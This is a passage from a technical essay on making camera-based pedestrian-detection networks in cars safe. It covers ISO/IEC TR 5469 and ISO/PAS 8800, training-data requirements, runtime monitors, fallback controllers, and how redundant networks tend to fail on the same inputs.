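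Annex A looks more encouraging than the 2017 analysis because it rates a large majority of the techniques as applicable. But it covers only Class I elements, and many of its entries are a single sentence stating that the technique also applies to AI. Some entries are puzzling. For example, it rates stateless design, in which software keeps nothing from one run to the next, as not appropriate for AI, even though a network that processes each picture separately has this design.

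According to another entry, developers need verified software for inference but not for collecting data. This is reasonable for a tool that only downloads pictures, but too lenient for one that handles labels. If an annotation program deletes the labels of people with prams from both the training and the test pictures, the network learns to ignore these people and the test counts its failure to detect them as correct. Software that handles test data should therefore be checked as thoroughly as the software in the car.

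### From operating conditions to pictures

Developers can specify the conditions in which a car must detect pedestrians, even though they cannot specify every pedestrian. In his example of a network for traffic signs, Hawkins describes such conditions in terms of both the world, including roads, weather and light, and the data that reach the network, such as image size and resolution. The developers refine both descriptions as they learn what affects the network's output.

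They then turn the conditions into requirements for the pictures. Hawkins uses four criteria:

- **Relevance:** the pictures must resemble those from the car's own camera and show signs found on British roads.
- **Accuracy:** the box that an annotator draws must contain the entire sign, even if something hides part of it.
- **Balance:** the development data must contain equally many examples of each type of sign.
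- **Completeness:** the pictures must include every viable combination of the listed conditions.

The last requirement is hard to meet. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, there are 74,304 cases, and his data set has only about 52,000 pictures. Some combinations are impossible, but the pictures will not be spread evenly over the rest.

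ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests borrowing a method from software testing and covering every *pair* of conditions instead of every combination. About twenty well-chosen combinations are enough for Hawkins's six conditions. But twenty combinations cannot include every set of three, so a developer who covered only pairs might never include an obscured sign in fog and low light. Hawkins adds pictures of such scenes to his final tests because experts consider them particularly hard. For more serious risks, the technical report mentions covering sets of three, which takes at least 64 combinations here.

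Developers seldom meet every data requirement at the first attempt. Hawkins starts with pictures from German roads, removes the signs that Britain does not use, and finds too few pictures with heavy rain. He fills the gap with artificial rain from a generative AI model and has people check a random sample. He also has too few pictures of warning signs for certain wild animals, so he merges these signs into one class. The merged class meets its size target, but each animal's sign is still rare within it. In the pedestrian data, a class called "person with an unusual outline" could likewise reach its target with only pictures of people carrying umbrellas and none of wheelchair users.

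A hazard analysis helps reveal such gaps by listing the situations in which a wrong output could hurt someone. Under clause 9.3.3 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, developers check that each situation has corresponding data. They also check that there are enough test images, that these include all reasonable variations of the situation, and that the network's outputs stay stable when an image changes slightly. Because these checks start from the list of hazards, they cannot reveal a situation missing from it.

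### Training and independent verification

During training, the main control is a record of what the developers did and why. Hawkins recommends a development log that includes the choice of model, the training techniques and the improvement each technique brought. In his example, the developers start with the weights of a network from an autonomous truck, which saves time because their vehicle encounters similar scenes. Gaps in the truck's training data may have left traces in those weights, so the log should cover that data too. Clause 10.3.5 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends keeping data under configuration control throughout the model's life, with records of their origin, their quality and who may access them.

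*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) adapts Automotive SPICE, a widely used model for assessing how car companies develop software. For the step "develop software architectural design", developers document the number of layers, the training algorithm and the type of data. They keep evidence for every step and explain it to an independent authority. Morikawa and Matsubara rate this process as fully capable of managing quality but unable to clarify the network's requirements or allow white-box tests, which examine its internal workings. Four techniques for explaining a network's decisions help only partially with these tasks. A complete log can show that the developers used the right pictures and settings, but it may not explain why the network missed a particular pedestrian.

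Training usually produces many candidate networks. Hawkins keeps 20% of the pictures as internal test data, uses them to find the candidates that meet the requirements, and selects the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. Because the developers used these pictures to choose the network, its score on them is probably too favourable. People outside the development team therefore create separate verification data for the final test.

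The pass mark in Hawkins's example is a mean average precision of 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The combined score is convenient for ranking networks but risky as a safety requirement, because better boxes can offset missed signs. Hawkins recognises this problem and requires the developers to justify why the threshold satisfies each underlying safety requirement.

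The verification data contain extra pictures at the extremes of the operating conditions. In one test, the selected network kept its score of 0.90 until the artificial haze reached a strength of 0.5. The network should spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. To show this, engineers would still have to convert the haze value into visibility in metres and measure how well drivers spot the signs in the same conditions.

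### Three mistakes in a training process

In a process failure modes and effects analysis, engineers apply the hardware method to the steps of the work and ask how each could go wrong. The analysis needs no failure rates for parts, so much of Khlaaf's objection to borrowing hardware methods doesn't apply. ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends it for finding sources of bias and limitation in training but gives no example rows. Three rows for the camera network could look like this:

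| Step and mistake | Cause | Effect | Detection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting: too few umbrellas | Test drivers recorded mostly in dry months | Network misses people under umbrellas | Count the encounters for each listed condition | Record in the rain, retrain, repeat all tests |
| Labelling: people pushing bicycles left unmarked | Instructions do not say whether they are pedestrians | Network ignores them, and the test counts this as correct | Have a safety engineer review a sample of the unmarked people | Rewrite the instructions, relabel training and test pictures, retrain |
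| Splitting: near-identical pictures in training and test data | Software assigns single video frames at random | Test result looks better than performance on the road | Search both sets for pictures from the same drive | Assign whole drives to one set, retrain, test on new drives |

The **umbrella** row is the easiest to handle, as long as someone has listed umbrellas as a condition. The count takes minutes, and the mistake does not damage the test, so independent testers can still discover the mistake if they go out in the rain.

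A second annotator is the obvious safeguard for the **bicycle** row. In an example about lane markings, ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes two independent annotators for each picture and a third for a random 10%. Suppose the pictures show 100,000 people and each annotator carelessly overlooks 2% of them. If their oversights are independent, both will miss about 40 of these people, and the third annotator will come across about four of those 40. The first two annotators will disagree about another 3,920 people, whom a supervisor can check.

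But carelessness did not cause the error in this row. If the instructions suggest that anyone with a bicycle is a cyclist, all three annotators will probably leave the same people unmarked. The extra annotators then help as little as a second chip running the same weights. A safety engineer who knows why the car needs the labels is more likely to notice the mistake.

The **splitting** row shows how a small technical choice can make the test evidence unreliable. Suppose the software puts a random fifth of all video frames in the test set and the rest in the training set. Each test frame has two neighbours, each a thirtieth of a second away, and the chance that both are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. So 96% of test frames have a near copy in the training data, and the network can score well by memorising those copies.

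Developers should deal with the labelling and splitting mistakes before the umbrella gap, even if they expect those mistakes to cause fewer accidents, because both corrupt the test meant to catch other mistakes.

### After the release

Roads and cameras change after a network has been developed, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of change. In data drift, the inputs no longer resemble the training data, for example because the carmaker switched to a new type of camera. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes. The technical report's example is a machine that must keep a safe distance from its operator. If the factory runs the machine faster, a distance that used to be safe no longer is, even though the sensor readings look the same.

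Carmakers can use incident reports to notice drift and to add scenes to later tests. However, a car cannot detect its own network's misses. It could save a recording whenever the driver brakes hard and the network has reported nobody, but this would not capture cases where the pedestrian stepped back in time. The recordings therefore give only a minimum count of misses. They are more useful for finding out what the missed people had in common than for measuring the miss rate.

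Once the carmaker has found a weakness, it will want to retrain the network. Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends planning for this during development, with a protocol that lists the events that can trigger a change and the actions that follow. It also rates impact analysis as applicable to AI. In ordinary software, engineers use it to find the modules a change affects, and may then retest only those. Morikawa and Matsubara, however, write that nobody can analyse the impact of retraining finely enough, so developers must validate the whole system again each time.

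Morikawa and Matsubara are right about the network, but impact analysis is still useful outside it. For instance, engineers can establish that the new weights leave the brake controller's code unchanged and its unit tests valid. They still have to test the complete car, because the controller will receive different lists of pedestrians.

In a sensible retraining protocol for the camera network, the developers would freeze the new weights and give them a version number. They would run the new network on every past miss and on a fixed collection of scenes that the old network handled correctly, and examine any of those scenes that the new one gets wrong. They would then test it on fresh encounters and repeat the fault injections. They would also keep the old weights so they could withdraw the update if the new network performed worse on the road.

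### Arguments, and who has to make them

Somebody has to use the requirements, logs and test reports from all this work to show that the car is safe enough. An assurance argument does this by breaking a main claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each one directly. The main claim might be that the camera network detects pedestrians well enough for emergency braking under the stated conditions. One smaller claim would be that the training data cover those conditions, with picture counts as evidence.

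The final draft of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), has a clause on such arguments that covers their context, the categories of evidence, the role of numerical targets alongside qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the finished argument. Another clause sets out a life cycle for data sets, from safety analysis and requirements through design and verification to maintenance. According to Hawkins, developers must be able to trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. They must also report any part of the input space where the network falls short, so that the engineers responsible for the car can compensate. These rules make gaps in the image data a safety issue that someone is responsible for, whereas ISO/IEC TR 5469 only describes good practice.

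An argument can be complete and still wrong, for example if the operating conditions omit wheelchair users. An independent evaluator therefore has to both question the conditions and check the references between documents.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York, where Hawkins works, and is not specific to cars. Its six stages cover the scope of the assurance, the safety requirements, data management, learning, verification and deployment, and each stage comes with a template for part of the argument. Hawkins's example for ISO/PAS 8800 similarly builds up the argument in fragments as the work advances. A carmaker could use AMLAS to write the argument that ISO/PAS 8800 requires.

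The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its counterpart learning assurance. It adds steps for managing data and training to the traceable development process for aircraft software. EASA draws this process as a W instead of a V because developers verify the model twice, first after training on the development computer and then in the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. The second check would be valuable for the camera network too, since converting its weights to 8-bit integers can change which pedestrians it detects. ISO/PAS 8800 similarly requires developers to evaluate how differences between the development computer and the target hardware could affect safety.

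The three approaches involve most of the same technical work and differ more in who judges it. A certifying authority has to approve an aircraft design before it flies, while AMLAS does not specify who reviews the argument.

### Standards in motion

ISO marked its car specification, ISO/PAS 8800, for revision only 14 months after publishing it. It first considered a new edition in several parts, again as a publicly available specification, which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard. ISO dropped the proposal for the second of these parts in March 2026 and has since started a successor series, ISO 8800. It has registered Part 2 of the new series, which is to contain general requirements and a safety life cycle for any type of AI. Later parts are to give more detailed rules for machine learning. Work on two accompanying technical reports, which the German standards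 institute DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began on 2 June 2026.

IEC 61508 discourages the use of artificial intelligence from SIL 2 upwards, but that entry is under review for a future edition, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469. The committee behind the technical report planned a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn its guidance into requirements. For aircraft, the engineering society SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have a joint committee working on a planned process standard, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, listed it under SAE's earlier number, AS6983. EASA set out learning assurance in concept papers, which guide applicants but are not binding.

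Planned dates for such documents are unreliable. Egawa and Mariani expected ISO/IEC TR 5469 in the summer of 2023, but it appeared in 2024. A carmaker that begins a network now will probably finish it under different documents, so it should keep the raw evidence, such as pictures, labels and test results, in a form it can rearrange for a new standard.

### Do such processes reduce failures?

There is little evidence that process measures prevent failures in neural networks. Salay and colleagues assessed which techniques fit learned components but did not measure whether those techniques prevent failures. Hawkins showed how to produce the required documents for one network but did not compare it with a network developed less carefully. Morikawa and Matsubara scored five safety approaches, including an assessed development process, for cost and difficulty. They describe the scores as rough,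 and none of the scores covers failures in use.

Certified aircraft software has a good safety record, which offers some support for disciplined development in general. This evidence applies poorly to neural networks, because nobody can trace their weights to requirements. It is also hard to separate the effect of the development process from the effects of experienced teams, long testing and redundant hardware.

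The evidence for individual steps is better. For example, the training penalty that Yan and colleagues tested more than halved the number of correct answers lost in an update, but hardly changed the overall error rate.

Studying a whole process would be much harder. A team that follows ISO/PAS 8800 once produces one network, and a million test encounters with that network provide a lot of evidence about it but very little about the process. Researchers would need many teams working on the same task with similar budgets, some following the process and some not, and few companies would pay for such a study.

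A carmaker can test parts of its process more cheaply. To find out whether a second annotator is worth the money, it could train ten networks on labels from one annotator and ten on labels from two, starting each network from different random weights, and compare how many people each group misses in the same carefully checked encounters. If both groups miss the same number, the money may be better spent on pictures taken in the rain.

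## Design measures that contain systematic errors

The network will miss some pedestrians however carefully the carmaker collects and labels its pictures, so the rest of the car has to keep those misses from causing accidents. Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, describes three kinds of design for this: switching to a back-up function when a monitor detects a problem, restricting the actions that the AI may take, and running several models and combining their outputs.

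Morikawa and Matsubara describe a monitor that would greatly simplify certification. Developers build the monitor to the required integrity level and, if it is sufficiently independent of the network, may treat the network as unrelated to safety. This works well when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A program can easily check that a robot arm stays inside its fence, but checking that a street contains no pedestrians is about as hard as detecting them. A monitor good enough to make the camera network unrelated to safety could replace that network. Carmakers therefore have to combine measures that each catch some of the errors.

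### Unfamiliar pictures

One kind of monitor checks whether a new picture resembles the training pictures. In a simple version, developers record the values that the training pictures produce in one of the network's last layers and calculate their average and spread. In the car, the monitor measures how far the new picture's values lie from that average and raises an alarm beyond a set distance. Looking at many values together matters because, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, simple limits on single inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data.

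This monitor can detect mud on the lens, or snow if all the training pictures show summer. It may also detect the pedestrian under an umbrella, but it could miss this case because most of the picture is an ordinary street and the network may respond to the umbrella much as it does to a bush. If the network overlooks an ordinary pedestrian in good light, the monitor will usually miss the error because nothing in the picture is unfamiliar.

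Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to establish what share of unfamiliar inputs such a monitor detects. Developers can measure its false alarm rate on a representative sample of the conditions the network is meant for, but nobody can collect a representative sample of everything else. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these monitors as a last line of defence and leaving them out of the failure calculation. The calculation can include simpler checks. In their example of a stop-sign detector meant for German roads, half of the uses outside the intended scope occur abroad, and satellite positioning detects 99% of those, so this check removes almost half of the calculation's allowance for out-of-scope use.

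False alarms can be very frequent. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter for blurred photographs of skin lesions. One setting removed 61% of the blurred pictures and 26% of the good ones, and a stricter setting removed 83% and 37%. The percentages for blurred pictures are rough, since they match 11 and 15 of the 18 that dermatologists had flagged. If 1% of pictures were blurred, only about one in 43 alarms at the milder setting would be correct. A dermatologist can take another photograph, but a driver who gets that many false warnings will soon ignore them all.

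### Impossible outputs and a second sensor

An output check examines the network's list of pedestrians. It can reject a detection if the person appears to move 20 metres from one frame to the next, and it can raise an alarm when somebody in the middle of the road vanishes from the list. These checks need little computation and also catch some hardware faults. They cannot catch a pedestrian whom the network never detected, because a list without that person is still physically plausible.

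Catching that miss requires information from another source, such as a radar that detects something solid in the car's path. The engineers then have to decide what the car does when the two sensors give conflicting readings. The following figures are invented and assume that the sensors' errors are independent.

| Rule | Missed encounters | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 10,000 hours |
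| Radar alone | 1 in 20 | Once in 100 hours |
| Brake if either reports a pedestrian | 1 in 20,000 | About once in 99 hours |
| Brake only if both do | About 1 in 20 | Almost never |

Braking when either the camera or the radar reports something makes misses twenty times rarer, but a fleet that drives four million hours a year would brake needlessly about 40,000 times instead of 400. Braking only when both report something almost eliminates needless braking but loses most of what the camera contributes. A compromise is to brake fully when both sensors report something, and to warn the driver or brake gently when only the radar does.

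### A simpler controller to fall back on

A fallback controller takes over after an alarm. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes it as built without AI, and it may only switch the power off. In the car, it could be a conventional program that brakes for any solid object the radar reports. When the monitor raises the alarm, a switch disconnects the network's output and the program takes control of the brakes. If the program runs on its own chip, it also helps when the network's chip crashes.

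A fallback does not help with a missed detection that triggers no alarm. It also needs time. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, and taking half a second to detect the problem and switch over adds another 7 metres. If the alarm comes when the pedestrian is 15 metres away, the fallback can reduce the impact speed but cannot prevent the collision. Switching the function off is acceptable only while an attentive driver is in charge.

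In this design, a false alarm replaces the network with a less reliable detector. Suppose the fallback uses the radar from the table, which misses one pedestrian in 20, and the monitor wrongly rejects 26% of encounters, as the blur filter did with good pictures. Even if the monitor caught every miss by the network, the car would miss 0.26 × 0.05, or 1.3%, of pedestrians, thirteen times as many as with the network alone. The engineers can avoid this by leaving the network connected and letting either channel brake, but the car would then brake needlessly more often.

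### Limits on what the car may do

A supervisor leaves control with the network but limits its commands to a safe range. In emergency braking, it might let the network reduce the car's speed by at most 20 km/h unless the radar confirms an obstacle. A false detection on a motorway then causes a jolt instead of a full stop. The limit works equally well against a bit flip, because it doesn't depend on why a command is wrong. However, the car brakes too little when the camera correctly detects a pedestrian that the radar has missed.

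Fixed limits are seldom enough for a moving car, which cannot change its speed at once. ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends barrier functions, a method from control theory that calculates a set of states the system can always stay inside, even under a limited worst case. For a car that drives itself, a simple version requires the stopping distance to fit into the distance d that the sensors have shown to be clear:

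vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. With 20 metres clear, a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the speed limit is about 52 km/h. If the engineers assume a wet road and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the limit falls to about 43 km/h. The lower value is safer, but the car also drives more slowly on dry days. According to the technical report, overly tight limits make the AI imitate the limiter, which defeats the purpose of using AI.

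The guarantee depends on the clear distance, d. If the supervisor gets d from the camera network and the network misses a pedestrian, the supervisor will also treat the road as clear. The supervisor therefore needs a separate source of information about the road.

### Confident and wrong

The network could also output a confidence score, but this score can be high even when the answer is wrong. Many classifiers end with a formula called softmax, which turns the scores for the possible answers into numbers that add up to 1. If "background" scores 5 and "pedestrian" scores 0, softmax gives background e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or more than 99%. Softmax only compares the scores with each other and does not measure whether the training data included anything similar. A network trained on images without umbrellas can therefore assign 99% to "background" when shown a person under one.

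Developers can calibrate a network's confidence so that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. But calibration holds only on average. Of 10,000 such answers, about 100 would be wrong, and all of them could involve people under umbrellas.

Other estimates of uncertainty take more computation. A Bayesian neural network uses a range of values for each weight, and dropout repeats the calculation with random parts of the network switched off. An ensemble runs several trained networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also mentions training a simpler second network to predict when the first can be trusted, and warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence.

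Kläs and colleagues show how much an uncertainty estimate could contribute to a safety calculation. Suppose the stop-sign detector misses about 200 of 100,000 signs and the estimate flags 85 of those misses. Because 200 is a small sample, they use a detection rate of 30% rather than the observed 42.5%. At that rate, the estimate raises the permitted miss rate in testing from about 0.0015 to 0.0021. This increase is justified only if the car can react to the warning in time, for example by slowing down or handing over to the driver. Their formula also has no term for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every picture would raise the permitted miss rate the most.

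Altering the picture slightly and asking again can also expose a doubtful answer. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) examined wrong answers to 500 images. In one of its two test domains, when at least three quarters of the models from other groups made the same mistake, the wrong answer stayed the same after the alteration 61% of the time, compared with 27% when at most a quarter did. In the other domain, the figures were 19% and 6%. A recheck is therefore least likely to expose the errors that a second network would probably make too.

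An ensemble also misses errors that all its members share, because their agreement makes it look certain. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives six examples in which three independently trained models that answer questions about images were all confident in the same wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the image. The examples were picked for this property, so they show only that such cases exist. Adding a second network helps less the more often it fails on the same inputs as the first.

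### Why two versions fail together

N-version programming is an old software technique that uses different designs for redundancy. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the computer runs them all, and a voter selects the majority output. Engineers hoped that independently written programs would fail independently, as redundant chips nearly do.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that independent development is not enough. In their model, each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it, and the average difficulty p is the failure probability of a single version. Two versions chosen independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so the probability that both fail on the next input is

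E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average over inputs and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs between them. The two versions fail independently only if every input the system meets is equally difficult.

Suppose 1% of encounters are difficult, with θ = 0.1, and the rest never cause a failure. Then

- one version fails with probability p = 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³
- under independence, two versions would both fail with probability p² = 10⁻⁶
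- in fact, they both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴

Joint failures are a hundred times as common as they would be if the two versions failed independently. When the first version fails, the encounter must be difficult, so the second fails 10% of the time instead of 0.1%. The second version is still worthwhile because it reduces failures by a factor of ten.

A majority vote among three versions does less well, with a total failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, because at least two of the three fail on a difficult encounter with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. On inputs where θ exceeds one half, a vote is more likely to fail than a single version. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a dark coat that no camera network can distinguish from the background, θ is 1 for those encounters, and adding more camera networks cannot bring the joint failure probability below 10⁻⁴.

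The model describes versions from the same pool. If the versions come from two different pools, such as camera networks and radar programs, each pool has its own difficulty function. The joint failure probability is then E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B), where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both. Suppose the camera has trouble only in darkness and the radar only near metal barriers. If darkness and barriers occur independently, the covariance is zero and the joint failure probability is p_A p_B. If barriers are rarer on dark roads than on lit ones, the covariance is negative and the joint failure probability is lower than p_A p_B.

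Testing and debugging make each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. If a carmaker repairs both its networks with the same list of missed pedestrians, both improve, but their remaining weaknesses will tend to be those the list doesn't cover.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

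Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

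Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99.03% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. In two tests, eight failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

Programs from different universities failed on the same tests. One program from Irvine failed 97 tests, and one from Virginia failed 94 of the same tests. Some of the mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. The most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

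Knight and Leveson caution that their result concerns one small application and does not show that N-version programming fails. Their counts support using a second version. On average, one program failed in about 700 of the million tests, and a pair failed together in about 13, so adding a second program cut failures by a factor of about 54. This benefit is large, but far smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently, when a pair would fail together in roughly 0.4 tests.

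### Do independently trained networks fail together?

ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies the idea to neural networks. Clause 10.2.4 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes training several models independently so that they are "unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test cases", but measurements of vision networks contradict this.

Cino and colleagues trained 25 networks to recognise skin diseases, using five architectures and five ways of dividing the data. All 25 networks misclassified the same 823 images. When they shuffled each network's errors at random among the images, the number that every network got wrong was usually between zero and three.

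They then showed six experienced dermatologists 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists were right 29.6% of the time on the difficult images and 66.2% on the others. Many of the shared errors therefore probably come from the images, some of which were blurred, and adding a sixth architecture would not help with those errors.

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) studied object detectors in a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. For each image, they calculated the share of objects that every detector in use got wrong, then averaged these shares across images. The average was 19.4% for one detector, YOLOv8n. Adding a detector with a different architecture reduced it to 9.6%, but it would have been about 3.4% if the two detectors' errors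 had been independent. Using five architectures together reduced it to 4.4%.

These percentages assume that something always picks the right version when the versions disagree, which a real voter cannot do. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, a majority vote among four of the detectors reached 0.609, slightly above the 0.588 of the best single detector. Adding the fifth and weakest detector lowered the vote's score to 0.559.

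Language models show a similar pattern, although many studies of them measure something slightly different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. These figures do not measure how often the models fail on the same question, which is what the technical report's statement concerns. They still matter for a comparator, because it raises no alarm when two wrong answers are identical.

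Assuming that models pick wrong answers at random also sets a lenient baseline, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this with 38 models and ten benchmarks, and still found more shared errors than expected by chance. The paper measured how differently two models write by compressing their texts together, which saves more space when the texts have similar patterns. The excess in shared errors was about half as large in the most different pairs as in the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, on a scale where 1 is the maximum). Differences in the meaning of the texts had almost no effect.

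*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can limit majority voting. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three companies' models correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among people. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

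The technical report's statement is therefore too optimistic as a general rule. Independent training makes joint failures rarer, but developers have to measure by how much. This dependence between networks also weakens Morikawa and Matsubara's proposal to treat wrong outputs from three or more redundant components as a "safe fault". ISO 26262 uses this category for, among other things, combinations of three or more independent faults, which need no further safety measures. Their proposal requires the components to be independent, and the evidence suggests that networks trained for the same task seldom are.

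A carmaker cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two redundant networks, because both may miss the same pedestrian. If each network has passed 3,000 encounters without a miss, the tests support a failure probability of about 10⁻³ for each network, but not 10⁻⁶ for the pair. Showing that directly would take about three million encounters, with at least one network detecting the pedestrian in each. ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Simulation can expose shared weaknesses in the scenes it includes, but a scene that nobody thought to photograph may also be missing from the simulator.

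### What should differ between the channels

**A different random seed** is the easiest change to make and probably the weakest. In Yan and colleagues' comparison of image classifiers, a network trained from a different seed repeated nearly four fifths of the errors. Running the same model again with new random draws has a similar weakness. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested models on tracing paths in images and found that when two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong colour sequence in 42 to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

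**A different architecture** helps more, though not always. Nagao and Machida found that two detectors from the YOLO family were both wrong on about 15% of objects, while FCOS and SSD were both wrong on only 7%, even though SSD was the weakest of the five original detectors on its own. But SSD and YOLOv5n had the most shared errors of all 21 pairs despite coming from different families, so developers have to test the pair they intend to use.

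**Different training data** address the umbrella gap directly, provided the second collection follows a different plan. Two fleets that both record in dry months will leave the same gap. The labels also need separate origins, because two networks whose labelers followed the same unclear instructions will both miss people pushing bicycles.

**A different team** or supplier gives only limited protection against shared errors. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers at two universities made the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that being from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of the agreement remains when the companies differ. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even across companies and architectures. The two best networks on the market may therefore be less diverse than one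 excellent network paired with one of a very different kind.

**A second sensor** can supply information that the first channel never had, but it has to be a different kind of sensor. Nagao and Machida ran one detector on images from five cameras mounted within 60 centimetres of the car's centre line, and it failed on about 10% of objects in all five views. When five architectures shared one camera, all five failed on 4% of objects. Darkness affects all five cameras, but radar does not depend on light and may detect the pedestrian in the dark coat.

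The driver is also a channel built differently from the network. Error consistency measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong about the same picture, corrected for chance. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of pictures by chance, so an actual agreement of 91% gives (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and vision models. People and networks share some errors, but a driver who is paying attention will see many of the pedestrians that the network misses.

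### Which measure works against which fault

Protection against one kind of fault often does nothing against another. In the table below, the mixed case is the car whose worn camera produces bright speckles that were not in the network's training data. The entries are for designs in which each added channel or check runs on separate hardware.

| Measure | Random fault in the network's chip | Systematic network error | Worn camera and gap in the training data |
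|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Corrects single flips in stored data | No effect | No effect |
| Identical second chip, same picture | Reveals most faults that change the output | No effect | No effect |
| Second network of a different design, same camera | Helps, but normal disagreements can hide small errors | Catches errors the two do not share | Helps if the second network tolerates speckles |
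| Radar as a second sensor | Can detect the pedestrian | Can detect the pedestrian, including one in a dark coat | Can detect the pedestrian |
| Monitor for unfamiliar pictures | Little effect, since the picture is normal | Catches some unfamiliar scenes | Good chance of noticing the speckles |
| Uncertainty estimate | Unreliable, since the fault may corrupt the estimate too | Catches doubtful answers, misses confident ones | Catches doubtful answers, misses confident ones |
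| Physical limits on the output | Catches impossible values and sudden disappearances | Misses people who were never detected | Misses people who were never detected |
| Conventional fallback controller | Works after an alarm | Works after an alarm | Works after an alarm, if it does not need the camera |
| Supervisor with its own sensor | Limits dangerous commands | Limits dangerous commands | Limits dangerous commands |
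| Retraining with suitable pictures | No direct effect, and may change which bit flips are dangerous | Can remove a known gap | Can make the speckles harmless |
| Replacing the damaged part | Restores the function | No effect | Restores the function until the next camera wears out |
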